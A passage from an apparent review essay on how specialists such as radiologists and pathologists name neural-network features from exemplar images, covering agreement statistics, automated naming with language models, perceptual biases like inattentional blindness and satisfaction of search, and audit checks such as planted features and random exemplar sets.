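A radiologist and a medical physicist looked at dozens of patches per unit. When they moved the mouse over a patch, the full mammogram appeared with the patch outlined in red. At least one of them named a medical phenomenon for 45 of the 60 units. The names included "spiculation" (spiky edges), "masses with smooth edges" and "benign vascular calcifications".

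### What do 45 named units prove?

The count of 45 doesn't measure how well the two specialists agreed. Both may have named the same 45 units, or they may have named entirely different ones and agreed only about the 15 units that neither named, which are 25% of the total. Even where both named a unit, they may have chosen different names.

Counting a unit as named when only one reader named it is also lenient. When Bolukbasi and colleagues showed two annotators sets of random sentences, at least one annotator saw a pattern in about half the sets. Readers may be less likely to invent patterns in mammogram patches than in sentences, but neither mammogram survey included random patches as a control, so it's hard to say how far above chance 75% is.

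Neither survey included lay readers, so we also can't tell which names needed a specialist. Someone with no medical training might have described "masses with smooth edges" as "smooth pale blobs", which would be about as useful for predicting the unit's response, but could hardly have come up with "benign vascular calcifications".

*DeepMiner* used the names on held-out mammograms. For each one, the researchers listed the names of the most influential units and compared them with the accompanying report. They scored the comparison by matching words in the two texts by similarity of meaning and averaging the results. The score was 0.627 for the most influential unit and 0.533 for the top eight.

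These scores are hard to interpret because there is no score for randomly assigned names to compare them with. Any two texts about mammograms share a lot of vocabulary. The method also represents words by the words that appear near them, which tends to make opposites such as "benign" and "malignant" look similar. Even a high score would not show that a unit responds to what its name describes. Testing that requires held-out prediction, which a later section covers.

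One mistake by the network shows why the missing test matters. The network classified a benign mass as malignant, and the unit that most influenced this decision was one the specialists had named for calcified vessels. If the name is right, the network was treating a harmless sign as evidence of cancer, which is the kind of error an auditor would hope to find. But the unit may respond to a wider range of bright structures, with vessels just dominating its top exemplars. That would suggest correcting the name rather than how the network uses the unit.

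Some of the names also combine a description with a diagnosis. One unit was named "malignant pleomorphic calcifications", where "pleomorphic" means varied in shape. A radiologist can see the shapes but needs a biopsy to establish that the tissue is malignant. The unit might respond to varied shapes whether or not there is cancer. An auditor who reads "malignant" in the name may assume that the model is right to use the unit, which is what the audit should determine. Recording the description and the link with disease in separate fields would be safer.

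### How often do specialists agree on ordinary findings?

If radiologists disagree about what a single X-ray shows, they will probably also disagree about what nine X-rays have in common. *CheXthought* (Sharma, Long and colleagues, 2026) measured disagreement about single X-rays by having 501 radiologists and trainees in 71 countries talk through chest X-rays aloud. At least two of them read each of 22,712 X-rays.

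They used kappa (κ), the measure from the covered-image experiment, which is calculated as follows:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose that two radiologists each report a finding in 5% of X-rays. If they did so at random, they would still agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of X-rays, nearly always because neither reported it. If they actually agree on 96.2%, then κ = (0.962 − 0.905) ÷ (1 − 0.905) = 0.60. Despite the 96.2% agreement, when one radiologist reports the finding, the other does so only 62% of the time. Sharma and colleagues used Fleiss' κ, a version that allows for more than two readers.

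The last column of the table shows the same calculation for other findings, with each finding set to appear in 5% of reports. This makes the values easier to compare, but 5% isn't the true frequency.

| Finding | κ | If one reader reports it, how often would another? |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax (air outside the lung) | 0.92 | 92% |
| Fracture | 0.70 | 72% |
| Lung lesion | 0.60 | 62% |
| Lung opacity | 0.44 | 47% |
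| Pneumonia | 0.30 | 34% |
| Other pleural findings | 0.23 | 27% |

Readers mostly agreed on fractures, which were rare but look distinctive. "Other pleural findings" covers thickening, plaques, calcification and scarring of the lung's lining, and readers tended to mention these individually. Sharma and colleagues conclude that vague labels cause more disagreement than rarity does. Experience improved agreement only a little, with an overall κ of 0.68 among the most junior trainees and 0.79 among fully qualified radiologists.

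These figures are more relevant to naming than checklist results would be, because the radiologists chose what to mention and the researchers categorized it afterwards. An auditor can reasonably trust a single radiologist's reading more for "pneumothorax" than for "pneumonia". For vaguer terms, the auditor should ask a second reader, or ask the first to describe what is visible instead of giving a diagnosis.

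Agreement can drop much further on synthetic images. Gustav, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability*, asked four pathologists to sort images into nine types of tissue from the large bowel. κ was 0.75 on real tissue but 0.31 on synthetic images optimised to activate the model's output for each type, even though the nine options were the same. The synthetic images represented whole classes rather than single features, but the result is a further reason to give specialists real exemplars.

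### Five people naming parts of birds

An early study, *Interactive Naming for Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (Hamidi-Haines, Qi and colleagues, 2018), used ordinary photographs of birds rather than mammograms. Five annotators sorted heatmaps of birds from 12 species into groups and named the groups. They didn't have to recognise the species, so the task required no special knowledge. The features came from a small added network that reproduced the original classifier's scores for each species from five features.

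For most species, the annotators left 20% to 40% of the heatmaps unnamed. They largely agreed on which ones. Most often all five named a heatmap, and next most often none of them did. Some of the unnamed heatmaps highlighted the background or the edge of the photograph. Hamidi-Haines and colleagues point out that these may be warning signs about the classifier, so an auditor shouldn't discard them.

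The annotators agreed more on how to group heatmaps than on what to name the groups. When the researchers matched one person's groups with another's, 78% of the heatmaps that both had named fell into matching groups. The names of matching groups meant the same thing only 57% of the time, weighted by the number of heatmaps. That figure rose to 98% when the researchers also counted pairs in which one name included the other, as "wing" includes "open wing", so most of the disagreement over names was about how specific to be.

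Comparing names word for word would make readers of exemplars look less consistent than they are. But counting two names as a match whenever one is a broader term for the other can be too generous in medicine. For example, "calcifications" covers "malignant pleomorphic calcifications", but whether calcifications are malignant matters to the patient.

Hamidi-Haines and colleagues also mixed the heatmaps from a species' different features, so the annotators didn't know which ones belonged together. On average, only about half of a feature's named heatmaps ended up under its most common name. Readers of the usual exemplar grid know that all the images come from one feature, which encourages them to look for something in common. The bird study included weaker activations as well as the strongest, so specialists might group top exemplars more consistently. An auditor could test this by shuffling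 the top exemplars of several features and asking specialists to sort them before naming anything.

### Patterns that have no professional name

Professional vocabulary makes names more precise and connects them to what a field already knows. A radiologist who reads "fine linear branching calcifications" knows roughly how likely cancer is. But a specialist may force an unfamiliar pattern into the nearest standard term or dismiss it as noise. *DeepMiner* proposes using the method to discover new visual signs in diseases that doctors understand less well, and specialists would have no word for those signs.

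Research on chess suggests that experts can learn such patterns from examples. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) studied AlphaZero, which taught itself chess without human games. They looked for directions in its activations that its own games explained better than human games did, and kept those that another AI could learn from. For each direction, they selected chess positions to illustrate it, much as exemplars illustrate a feature.

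Four grandmasters first chose moves in a set of positions, then saw AlphaZero's lines for the same positions, and finally tried new positions based on the same ideas. All four improved. Going by the percentages and puzzle counts, together they found AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 positions (25%) at first and 24 of 52 (46%) at the end.

The experiment had no group that practised without seeing AlphaZero's lines, and some positions may have been harder than others, so learning the ideas may not explain all of the improvement. Still, the grandmasters' comments suggest they understood at least some of the ideas. One explained why a queen move that AlphaZero preferred was useful, but called a later pawn advance in the plan "not natural".

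Labelling these ideas tends to oversimplify them, according to the published version of the study, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025). In one example, most players would continue an attack on the enemy king with a rook, but AlphaZero pulls its queen back to regroup on the other side of the board. The researchers describe the idea only roughly, as manoeuvres that span the whole board. A grandmaster asked to name it might have said "regrouping", which would also fit many unrelated positions.

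In the final round, the grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose a different one. Schut and colleagues suspect that they defaulted to familiar strategies. If radiologists behave similarly, they might notice something odd in a feature's exemplars and still report the nearest textbook finding. Nobody asked the grandmasters to name anything, so this is only an analogy. But it takes little effort to add an answer such as "these images share something that I have no term for" and let the radiologist mark where it is.

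### Names written by language models

A language model can name thousands of features without fatigue. Automated methods vary in how much they depend on professional vocabulary. *Mammo-CLIP Dissect* (2025) labels the neurons of a mammography model by matching them to a predefined list of clinical concepts, so a pattern that isn't on the list can't get its own name.

In *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders*, Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues (2025) let GPT-4o name features freely. They studied MAIRA-2, a model that drafts reports on chest X-rays, and divided its activations into 16,384 features. GPT-4o named nearly all of them from 50 examples each, and a language model then used each name to predict whether the feature would be active in up to 200 other examples. Each name's score combined the share of active examples the language model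 found with the share of its active predictions that were correct.

Only 288 names, or 1.8%, scored above 0.75, while 46% scored below 0.5, which the researchers treat as chance level. Many of the poor names were vague. For example, seventeen features received the name "Comparative analysis of current and prior imaging findings." A low score may mean that the feature has no clear meaning or that GPT-4o missed it, and the test can't distinguish between the two.

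One of the best-scoring names described the use of the word "however" in clinical findings. Radiologists have no term for a feature like that, and a specialist looking for signs of disease might have overlooked it. But GPT-4o had a serious disadvantage too, because Bouzid and colleagues gave it only the text that came with each X-ray. They doubted that it could read the images reliably. If a feature responded to a faint mark on the film, GPT-4o would have had to name it from the accompanying reports alone.

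A model that sees the images may still base its names on other information. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, MedGemma saw the exemplars together with details such as scan type, body part and patient demographics. A name such as "abdominal CT of an older patient" could come from those details alone. The paper calls expert evaluation a key next step.

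In *Explanations that Transfer* (Bouchacourt and Brison, 2026), five medical experts checked feature descriptions instead of writing them. The features came from a system that searches medical texts. MedGemma described each feature from the passages and questions that activated it most, plus two passages that didn't activate it. The experts then read a description and a new passage and rated how likely the feature was to be active, from 1 ("definitely not") to 4 ("definitely yes").

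The five medical experts' average ratings gave the right answer for 27 of 30 passages and had a correlation of 0.81 with the correct answers. In all three mistakes, the experts expected an active feature to be inactive. This is good evidence that people can use machine-written names, at least for the best features. The researchers drew the 30 features from the 60 that had scored highest for interpretability, so ratings for typical features would probably be less accurate. Averaging five people's ratings also cancels out mistakes that a single reader would make. Because all five were medical experts, the result doesn't show whether the task needs medical knowledge. Lay readers could probably match a description that mentions kidney stones to a passage about kidney stones, though not to one that uses only the word "urolithiasis".

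Bouchacourt and Brison also had MedGemma make the predictions. On texts from the same collection, its predictions had a correlation of 0.44 with the correct answers when it used written descriptions, and 0.31 when it used the exemplars directly. A good name can apparently be more useful than the examples behind it, though the test used a small version of MedGemma, and the human experts did not try the task with exemplars alone.

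### Naming features from pathologists' outlines

Specialists can also supply names without looking at any exemplars. Pathologists grade prostate cancer by sorting the arrangement of its glands into Gleason patterns 3, 4 and 5, with 5 the most aggressive. In *Transferable Named Sparse Features for Morphology-based Gleason Grading*, Zafeiriou, Kallipolitis and Maglogiannis (2026) started with 812 small tissue samples on which three pathologists had each outlined structures such as cribriform (sieve-like) glands. A sparse autoencoder represented each small square of tissue with 2,048 features.

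For each type of structure, the researchers trained a simple formula to predict from the features how many of the three pathologists had marked each square. A penalty kept the number of features in each formula low, and the researchers named the remaining features after the structure. This gave names to 69 features, covering six types of structure. Using the share of pathologists who marked a square, rather than a single agreed label, preserves their disagreement. But the researchers also adjusted the autoencoder while training the formulas, so they partly shaped the features to fit the names.

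They then removed the named features and ran the grading network on the rest. Removing the features named for a pattern reduced the number of tissue squares assigned to it by 98% for pattern 3, 49% for pattern 4 and 90% for pattern 5. Removing random sets of unnamed features, matched for number and activity, changed the totals by between −15% and +31%. This test can show whether a model relies on a feature, which exemplars alone can't. About half of the pattern 4 assignments remained, so some of the evidence for that pattern must lie in unnamed features.

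However, a feature can matter a great deal and still have the wrong name. Zafeiriou and colleagues used 203 other samples to check which structure the pathologists had marked most disproportionately where each feature was active. That structure matched the name for all 16 features named for well-formed glands and 20 of the 24 named for cribriform glands, but for only one of the five named for comedonecrosis, which is dead tissue inside a tumour. Yet removing those five features eliminated 65% of the pattern 5 results. They overlap heavily with the features for cords, another pattern 5 structure, because comedonecrosis and cords often occur together in the pathologists' outlines. A pathologist would still have to look at the exemplars of the four mismatched features to find out what they respond to.

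## Biases in reading exemplars and how to check for them

A specialist can still misread nine pictures of a familiar subject by overlooking something in plain view or by settling on the first idea that fits. Psychologists have measured such biases in people who read scans, compare fingerprints or solve number puzzles. Only one of these biases, seeing patterns in random material, has been tested directly on exemplars of network features. An auditor has to assume that the others may also affect how people read exemplars, and measure them in the actual readers.

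### Missing what nobody asked about

People often miss an unexpected object in full view while they concentrate on something else, an effect called inattentional blindness. In *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again* (2013), Drew, Võ and Wolfe asked 24 radiologists to search five chest CT scans for lung nodules. The last scan contained a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty of the radiologists missed it, and eye tracking showed that more than half of those 20 had looked straight at it. All 25 people without medical training missed it too.

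Four radiologists and no lay people noticed the gorilla, but Hults, Ding and colleagues (2024) caution in *Inattentional blindness in medicine* that so few people noticed it that the experiment can't settle whether expertise gives some protection. If expertise made no difference, all four who noticed would still be radiologists about 5% of the time.

Radiologists can miss a real disease they aren't looking for, not only an irrelevant object such as a gorilla. Williams, Carrigan and colleagues (2021), in *The invisible breast cancer*, had 50 radiologists mark lung nodules in a series of CT scans. The last scan also showed a breast tumour 9.1 cm across, and 33 of the 50 failed to report it. Those who missed it had about as much experience as those who saw it, and specialists in chest imaging did no better than the rest. The true miss rate may be slightly higher, because Williams and colleagues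 counted anyone who said yes when asked directly about breast cancer as having seen the tumour. Three of those 17 had said no to an earlier, more general question.

Another 30 radiologists saw the same scan with a list of possible findings that included a breast mass, and only one missed the mass. The tumour was therefore easy to see for anyone who considered it. For an auditor, the wording of the question may matter more than the reader's seniority. But naming the target is not always enough. *A salient, expected target in an unexpected setting can produce inattentional blindness* (Ernst, Horstmann and colleagues, 2025) reports that people can miss even a conspicuous object they are looking for if the setting is unexpected.

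Expertise may make the problem worse when the object resembles something experts have learned to ignore. Robson and Tangen (2023), in *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, blended a large gorilla into a fingerprint as thickened ridges, which examiners learn to disregard because finger pressure varies. Two of 20 professional analysts noticed it, compared with nine of 20 novices. Six analysts and four novices noticed a small gorilla at the edge of the print, which is not a significant difference. The large-gorilla result is fragile. It is no longer significant when counting only people who spotted the gorilla during the task, and the analysts were on average about twice as old as the novices.

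In a similar result described by Hults and colleagues, 42% of anaesthetists watching a video of an operation noticed the patient's head move, compared with 83% of medical students. But in a simulated traffic stop, 33% of experienced police officers missed a gun on the dashboard, compared with 58% of trainees. Both results make sense if experts have learned through their work what to look for and what to skip. Consistent with this, experts in a study described by Waite and colleagues were more sensitive to medically important findings, such as nodules, than to unimportant ones.

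None of these experiments used exemplars of network features. If the bias carries over to them, it will depend on what the auditor asks. Wu and colleagues asked specialists in their surveys how each phenomenon was associated with breast cancer. A radiologist with that question in mind might describe the mass in each of nine patches and never mention the small metal marker beside it, which technicians sometimes stick on the skin over a lump the patient can feel.

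An auditor can test for this by planting a feature with a known second cause. The auditor invents a rule, such as that the feature responds to masses and to metal markers, and picks nine patches that show both. The auditor then mixes this set in with the real ones, using the same layout and heatmap style. Readers should mention both masses and markers, but they don't have to work out which one matters.

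Hults and colleagues set out three conditions for a valid test of inattentional blindness. The object must be entirely unexpected, people must be able to do the main task without noticing it, and the researcher must measure directly whether they noticed it. Once people have spotted one planted object or answered a question about it, they will look out for others, so each reader provides only one clean result. Even a few readers can be informative, because if two thirds of readers would miss the planted object, the chance that three readers would all notice it is only about 4%.

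The planted set should come last if the auditor wants to measure how carefully people read the other sets. To make people read more carefully, it is better to show them a planted set first and reveal the answer. Planting also works with text. In *Don't blink*, Kates, Perche and colleagues (2021) hid either a misplaced examination finding or a quotation from *Doctor Who* in one of four radiology reports that physicians had to interpret.

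### Reporting only the first pattern

Radiologists who find one abnormality in an image may fail to report another. Researchers call this satisfaction of search, because they originally thought the first finding satisfied people and made them stop looking. In *Satisfaction of Search in Chest Radiography 2015*, Berbaum, Krupinski and colleagues (2015) had 20 radiologists read 64 chest X-rays twice, once with a simulated nodule added and once without. Half of the X-rays also showed some other abnormality.

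In film-era experiments, adding a nodule made radiologists less accurate at detecting the other abnormalities. In 2015, adding a nodule had no measurable effect on accuracy (p = .93), but it made radiologists more reluctant to report the other abnormalities (p < .001). They spent as long on the X-rays as before. *The impact of fatigue on satisfaction of search* found the same reluctance in 20 radiologists near the end of a working day.

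People rarely stop searching as soon as they have found something, so the original explanation for why they miss a second target is mostly wrong, according to a review by Adamo, Gereke and colleagues (2021), *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”*. In one study, radiologists had looked directly at about 90% of the abnormalities they missed. The first finding may lead people to look for more of the same kind, or it may take up attention and memory that they need to find the second. Each idea has some support, but neither explains all the results.

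The effect may also be smaller than many laboratory studies suggest. People tend to find the easier of two targets first, so second targets are harder on average, and comparing them with targets that appear alone can overstate the effect. Becker, Anderson and Brascamp (2020) corrected for this in *A novel, unbiased approach to evaluating subsequent search misses*. After the correction, the effect was no longer significant in two of their own data sets. In a third, from another team, it shrank but remained significant.

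Specialists are also prone to satisfaction of search, which was first noticed in radiologists. Undergraduates searching for letters on a screen show it too. Marking the first finding doesn't prevent it. *Does Computer-Aided Diagnosis for Lung Tumors Change Satisfaction of Search* tested computer prompts that always pointed to the nodule, and accuracy for the other abnormalities still fell from 0.68 to 0.65, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The drop is small, but it suggests that a heatmap over one part of an exemplar won't make a reader look for a second cause elsewhere.

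This evidence comes from searches for two targets in one image, so applying it to exemplars requires a further inference. A reader might name the masses in seven of nine patches and not mention that the other two show only a printed label. Here the two patterns are in different images, and the reader may have noticed the labels but thought them not worth reporting.

Requiring a second hypothesis should reduce that kind of reluctance. After naming the feature, the reader has to write down another property that could explain the exemplars and list any images that the first name doesn't fit. Some of the second hypotheses will be far-fetched, so the auditor should test them before treating them as findings.

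Another check comes from laboratory experiments in which people missed fewer second targets if the first one disappeared once they had found it. An auditor can similarly remove the exemplars that fit the reader's first label, or cover the part of each image it describes, and ask the reader what the images still have in common. If "masses" is a complete description, the reader should find little else.

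General reminders look less promising. An early checklist study found no benefit, but its readers had to turn away from the image to use the list, as *The Influence of a Vocalized Checklist on Detection of Multiple Abnormalities* (2016) notes. Specific questions are probably better than broad ones. In *How did I miss that?*, people missed 3.6% of targets when searching for particular objects but 36.6% when searching for anything from certain categories. An auditor should therefore ask "Is there any text or metal in these images?" rather than "Is there anything unusual?" Having readers think aloud may also help, because Adamo and colleagues report that radiologists who did so made fewer of these errors.

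### Missing what is rare

People miss more targets when targets are rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe measured this in a working breast-screening service. Over nine months they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in one session, where half showed cancer, they missed 12%.

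The two settings also differed in that no patient's care depended on the later session. But all the readers were specialists, so expertise doesn't remove the effect. Because the experiment had no lay readers, we can't tell from it whether expertise reduces the effect.

A large audit creates conditions similar to those in the mammography experiment, although nobody in that experiment read exemplars. If ten of 1,000 features respond to something a model should not use, a reader will see about a hundred ordinary features for every worrying one. After dozens of features for skin, muscle and fat, the reader may assume that a feature for hospital labels is harmless too. At the experiment's miss rates, the reader would miss three of the ten, compared with about one if worrying features were common.

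An auditor can make problem features more common by planting known ones, perhaps in one of every five sets. The share of planted features that a reader misses gives an estimate of the miss rate, but the estimate is too low because readers miss fewer problems when problems are more common. Readers who expect problems are also likely to raise more false alarms, so someone else should re-examine the features they flag.

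*Great expectations* reports that minor differences in the initial instructions strongly affect how people search when they get no feedback. People who name features usually get none, so every reader should receive the same written statement of how often problems are likely to occur.

### The pull of the previous image

An image can look more similar to the previous one than it is. This effect, called serial dependence, is useful in daily life because objects rarely change from one second to the next, but it causes errors when unrelated images follow one another.

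In *Serial dependence in the perceptual judgments of radiologists*, Manassi, Ghirardo and colleagues (2021) tested 13 radiologists, a few of them still in training. Each saw a pale, blurred shape on a mammogram for half a second, then adjusted another shape until it seemed to match. The 147 shapes formed a ring, each slightly different from its neighbours, so the researchers could measure every error in steps around the ring.

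The radiologists' answers shifted towards the previous shape by about 13% of the distance between the previous and current shapes. The effect lasted for up to ten seconds and occurred only when the two shapes were fairly similar. The answers of eleven students with no medical training shifted by about 14%, so expertise made the radiologists neither less nor more susceptible.

A shift of 1.3 steps is small next to the radiologists' average error of about nine steps. But if several people judge the images in the same order, the shift doesn't cancel out across them the way random errors tend to.

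Later experiments used more realistic images. *Serial dependence in perception across naturalistic generative adversarial network-generated mammogram* (Ren, Canas-Bajo and colleagues, 2023) found the same pull when non-experts matched artificial mammograms made to look real. *Serial Dependence in Dermatological Judgments* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2023) analysed 756,001 judgements of real skin lesions by 1,137 users of an app, mostly medical students. The error rate rose by up to 4.1 percentage points when the previous lesion had seemed moderately similar in malignancy. The users learned the right answer after every image, which readers of exemplars don't, so the size of the effect may be different for those readers.

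Even the direction of the pull is uncertain for exemplars, which people can study for as long as they like. Manassi and colleagues cite experiments in which longer viewing had the opposite effect, making an image look denser after people had looked at fatty breast tissue. The pull is most likely to matter if readers rate exemplars quickly, one at a time. More than ten seconds usually pass between one feature and the next. A reader may remember a word such as "spiculated" for longer than that and use it again for the next set of slightly irregular masses, but this would be a different effect, which these experiments did not measure.

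Giving each reader the features in a different random order prevents the same influence from affecting everyone, though the previous feature can still influence each reader. It also lets the auditor check for that influence. The app study did this by comparing the effect of the previous image with that of the next one, which can't have influenced a judgement already made.

To check whether order affects names, the auditor can compare them with names from readers who saw the features in other orders. If one reader sees features A, B and C in that order, the auditor compares this reader's name for B with the other readers' names for A and for C. If, over many such triples, the reader's names for the middle feature are closer to the others' names for the first feature than to their names for the third, the order has influenced the reader. A small audit will detect only a strong influence, but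 shuffling the order is worthwhile regardless.

### Testing only what fits the guess

Once readers have an idea of what a feature responds to, they must decide which further images to look at. In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason published an experiment on how people test hypotheses. He told 29 students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a rule, and they tried to discover it by proposing other sets of three numbers and hearing whether each one fitted. Many guessed something like "even numbers going up by two" and proposed sets such as 8, 10, 12, which fitted because the actual rule was that the numbers increase. Only six students gave the right rule without first announcing a wrong one.

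Trying cases that fit one's guess is often sensible, as Klayman and Ha showed in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing* (1987). They called it positive testing, and showed that its value depends on how the guess relates to the truth. Let *G* be the set of images that fit the guess, *F* the set that activates the feature, and *N* the number of images in the probe dataset. The chance that one randomly chosen image reveals a mistake is

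for an image that fits the guess: 1 − |*G* ∩ *F*| ÷ |*G*|

for an image that doesn't: (|*F*| − |*G* ∩ *F*|) ÷ (*N* − |*G*|)

where |*G* ∩ *F*| is the number of images in both sets. The table applies this to a dataset of 10,000 mammogram patches. In the first row, the guess is partly right. In the second, a radiologist has chosen a name that is too narrow, the risk raised earlier for specialists who use precise clinical terms.

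| Guess | What activates the feature | Chance that an image fitting the guess reveals the mistake | Chance that any other image does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masses (100 patches) | 100 patches, 60 of them masses | 40% | 0.4% |
| Fine linear branching calcifications (50 patches) | All 500 patches with bright specks, including those 50 | 0% | 4.5% |

In the first case, looking at more masses is by far the best test. In the second, the radiologist could look at every branching calcification in the dataset and never find a counterexample. The best test there is a patch with bright specks that don't branch, because any of the 450 would reveal the mistake. Domain expertise could therefore make positive testing more harmful, because it makes the first guess narrower.

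A specialist is also well placed to think of that test. In *Chess Masters' Hypothesis Testing* (2004), Cowley and Byrne found that masters often looked for replies that would refute their own plans, while novices tended to look for replies that would make their plans work. Radiologists may be less critical of their own readings, because they have no opponent who will exploit a bad feature name.

None of this research used exemplars of network features, but the usual display of exemplars encourages positive testing. In the first survey by Wu and colleagues, for example, the name "branching calcifications" might fit the preview because branching calcifications are the brightest specks. The name would then probably fit the rest of the top-activating patches too, and the reader would become more confident in it without having tested it.

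An auditor can let readers request images and see how strongly each one activates the feature. Before each request, the reader writes down whether the image fits the current name and what response they expect. With ten requests per feature, the auditor might require at least three for images that resemble the exemplars but don't fit the name. A reader whose records show only three such requests, with the other seven for images that fit the name, probably deserves less trust on narrow names.

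Readers could also be asked to name the images that would leave the feature inactive. This check is adapted from a variant of Wason's task in which Tweney and colleagues (1980) told people that every set of three numbers was either "DAX" or "MED" and asked for both rules. In this version, 60% got the answer right the first time. A radiologist who has to describe the inactive group may realise that the exemplars don't rule out the feature also activating on specks that don't branch.

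The first guess can just as easily be a name from another person or a language model. *Let us talk about mistakes*, a guide to errors in radiology, advises radiologists to make their own interpretation before reading anyone else's. Readers of exemplars should likewise write down a name before seeing an automatically generated one.

### Expecting the network to agree with the reader

People who don't know how a model works tend to assume that it will judge as they do. Yang and colleagues tested this in *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian teaching* (2021) by asking lay people to predict how a network would classify ordinary photographs. Participants expected its answers to match their own, but were less likely to do so when given explanations. Folke and colleagues, from the same group, summarise the result as examples helping people recognise when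 the network would be right and heatmaps helping them spot its errors.

Their experiment with radiology trainees suggests that some of the bias persists despite medical training. The participants rated from 0 to 100 how sure they were that an X-ray showed a collapsed lung, then predicted the network's answer on the same scale. When the network detected a collapsed lung, each extra 10 points in a participant's own rating went with about 4 extra points in the prediction, though the plausible range is wide, from 1 to 6 points. When the network did not detect one, there was no such relationship.

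Without a lay group, the experiment can't show whether radiologists project more than other people. They might, because radiologists have firm opinions to project, while lay people who can't read an X-ray have little to go on except the examples. But the trainees succeeded at predicting a network that was often wrong, so they were not simply projecting.

Both studies concerned a model's decisions rather than its features. A reader of exemplars might assume that a feature follows the boundaries of a medical category. For example, a radiologist who has named a feature "malignant calcifications" may expect it to ignore a hardened artery, as a radiologist would, but the feature may respond to both.

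To check whether a reader is treating a feature as a copy of the human concept it is named after, the auditor asks the reader to go through a set of new images twice. The reader first marks which images show the thing in the name, then predicts which images will activate the feature. If the two lists are identical, the reader is treating the feature and the concept as the same. The reader may be right, but the auditor can only find out by comparing the predictions with the network's actual responses.

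The auditor should choose about half the images from cases where the radiologist's category and the feature's activation disagree, and report the results for those separately. If the two agree on 30 of 40 images, someone who just projects the category onto the feature will predict 75% of the responses correctly and seem to understand the feature, despite getting the other ten wrong.

### Random images presented as exemplars

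The checks so far mostly catch what readers miss, but readers can also find a pattern where there is none. In an experiment by Bolukbasi and colleagues, at least one of two annotators found a pattern in about half of the sets of random sentences. The experiment did not compare specialists with lay people. A radiologist knows more terms and so might more easily find one that fits nine random mammogram patches, but also knows which features are common in any mammogram and therefore mean little.

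To check for this bias, the auditor can copy the experiment by drawing images at random from the probe dataset, presenting them in the same layout as the real exemplars, and mixing these sets in with the others. The random sets need highlighted regions similar in size to those in the real exemplars but randomly placed, because a heatmap from the feature would show what it responds to. Readers should know that some sets may have no pattern, because otherwise they may feel obliged to name one for every set.

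The results make it possible to correct the number of features that readers name. If *r* is the share of features with a real pattern, readers name all of those, and they also name a share *q* of the rest by mistake, then

share named = *r* + (1 − *r*) × *q*

For 45 of the 60 units in *DeepMiner* (75%), at least one of two specialists named a pattern. If they had been as lenient as the BERT annotators, they would have named a pattern in about half of the units that had none, and only about 30 of the 60 units would have a real pattern. The specialists may well have been stricter, but checking this takes more than a handful of random sets. A reader who names a pattern in none of ten random sets could still have a true error rate of up to 26%, at 95% confidence. With none in 30 sets, the limit is still about 10%.

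Random images test the reader, but they don't show whether the feature is meaningful. In BERT, the top sentences for random directions did resemble one another, so a careful reader would have been right to name what they shared. An auditor who wants to claim that a network's features are special also needs the top exemplars for random directions.

Planted features and random sets work best together, because a reader could find every planted cause by reporting a second pattern in every set, or avoid all mistakes on the random sets by never reporting one. The auditor can count each planted cause the reader finds as a hit and each second pattern reported in a random set as a false alarm, then calculate d′, the measure used earlier for radiologists' judgements at a glance. A reader who finds 84% of the planted causes but also reports a second pattern in 84% of the random sets has a d′ of zero.

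## Testing and scoring what readers have understood

Planted features and random sets can show that a reader overlooks causes or invents patterns, but they can't show whether the reader's name for a real feature is right. An auditor has to check that by comparing the reader's predictions with the network's response to new images. Even then, people sometimes predict correctly without understanding the feature.

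### Correct answers without understanding

Readers can pass the forced-choice test partly by elimination, using the weakly activating images. To measure how much this helps, Colin and colleagues took two networks from the 2023 study by Zimmermann and colleagues, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32, and replaced the top exemplars with images from the middle of the ranking, at place 25,000 of 50,000. Such images reveal almost nothing about a feature, so people who relied on them alone would have been right 50% of the time. Participants were right 60.0% of the time on ResNet-50 and 53.6% on ViT-B/32.

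Zimmermann and colleagues had found ResNet-50 slightly easier to interpret than ViT-B/32, with 83% correct answers against 80%. When Colin and colleagues subtracted the new baselines, the ranking reversed. ResNet-50 was 23 points above its baseline and ViT-B/32 was about 27 points above its own.

Subtraction isn't the only possible correction, though, and it favours the network with the lower baseline. A score can rise at most 40 points above a baseline of 60%, but 46.4 points above one of 53.6%. Suppose instead that readers understand a share *k* of the features, always get those right, and fall back on elimination for the rest. Then

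score = *k* + (1 − *k*) × baseline

*k* = (score − baseline) ÷ (1 − baseline)

which is how κ corrects for chance agreement. This gives 23 ÷ 40 = 57.5% for ResNet-50 and 26.4 ÷ 46.4 = 56.9% for ViT-B/32, so the two networks come out level. The control experiment is good evidence that the original 3-point lead means little, but not that ViT-B/32 is really the easier network to interpret.

Baselines could differ between groups of readers too. A radiologist who sees nine weakly activating patches of fatty tissue may recognise that one of the test patches is also fatty and choose the other. A lay reader might not see the resemblance, so the radiologist would score higher without knowing any more about the feature. An auditor who compares the two groups should therefore run the control with both.

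Correcting for elimination doesn't make an easy test harder. In the harder version by Zimmermann and colleagues, how far a unit's score fell depended little on how well people had done on the easy version. So an auditor can't assume that the features with the best scores on extreme images are the ones people understand best over the rest of the activation range.

### Clicking on the feature

Colin and colleagues instead asked readers to click on a new photograph where the feature should respond, and to describe the feature in their own words. Neither task gives readers a set of answers to narrow down by elimination.

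To score a click, the researchers made a heatmap of the new photograph with a method called RISE, which hides random parts of an image and records how the activation changes. They looked up the heatmap's value at the clicked point and worked out *p*, the share of the image with a value no higher than that. They did the same for the heatmap's average value, which gives a second share, *m*. The score is

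0.5 × *p* ÷ *m*, if *p* is less than *m*

0.5 + 0.5 × (*p* − *m*) ÷ (1 − *m*), otherwise

so a click on a point of average value scores 0.5, and a click on the highest point scores 1.

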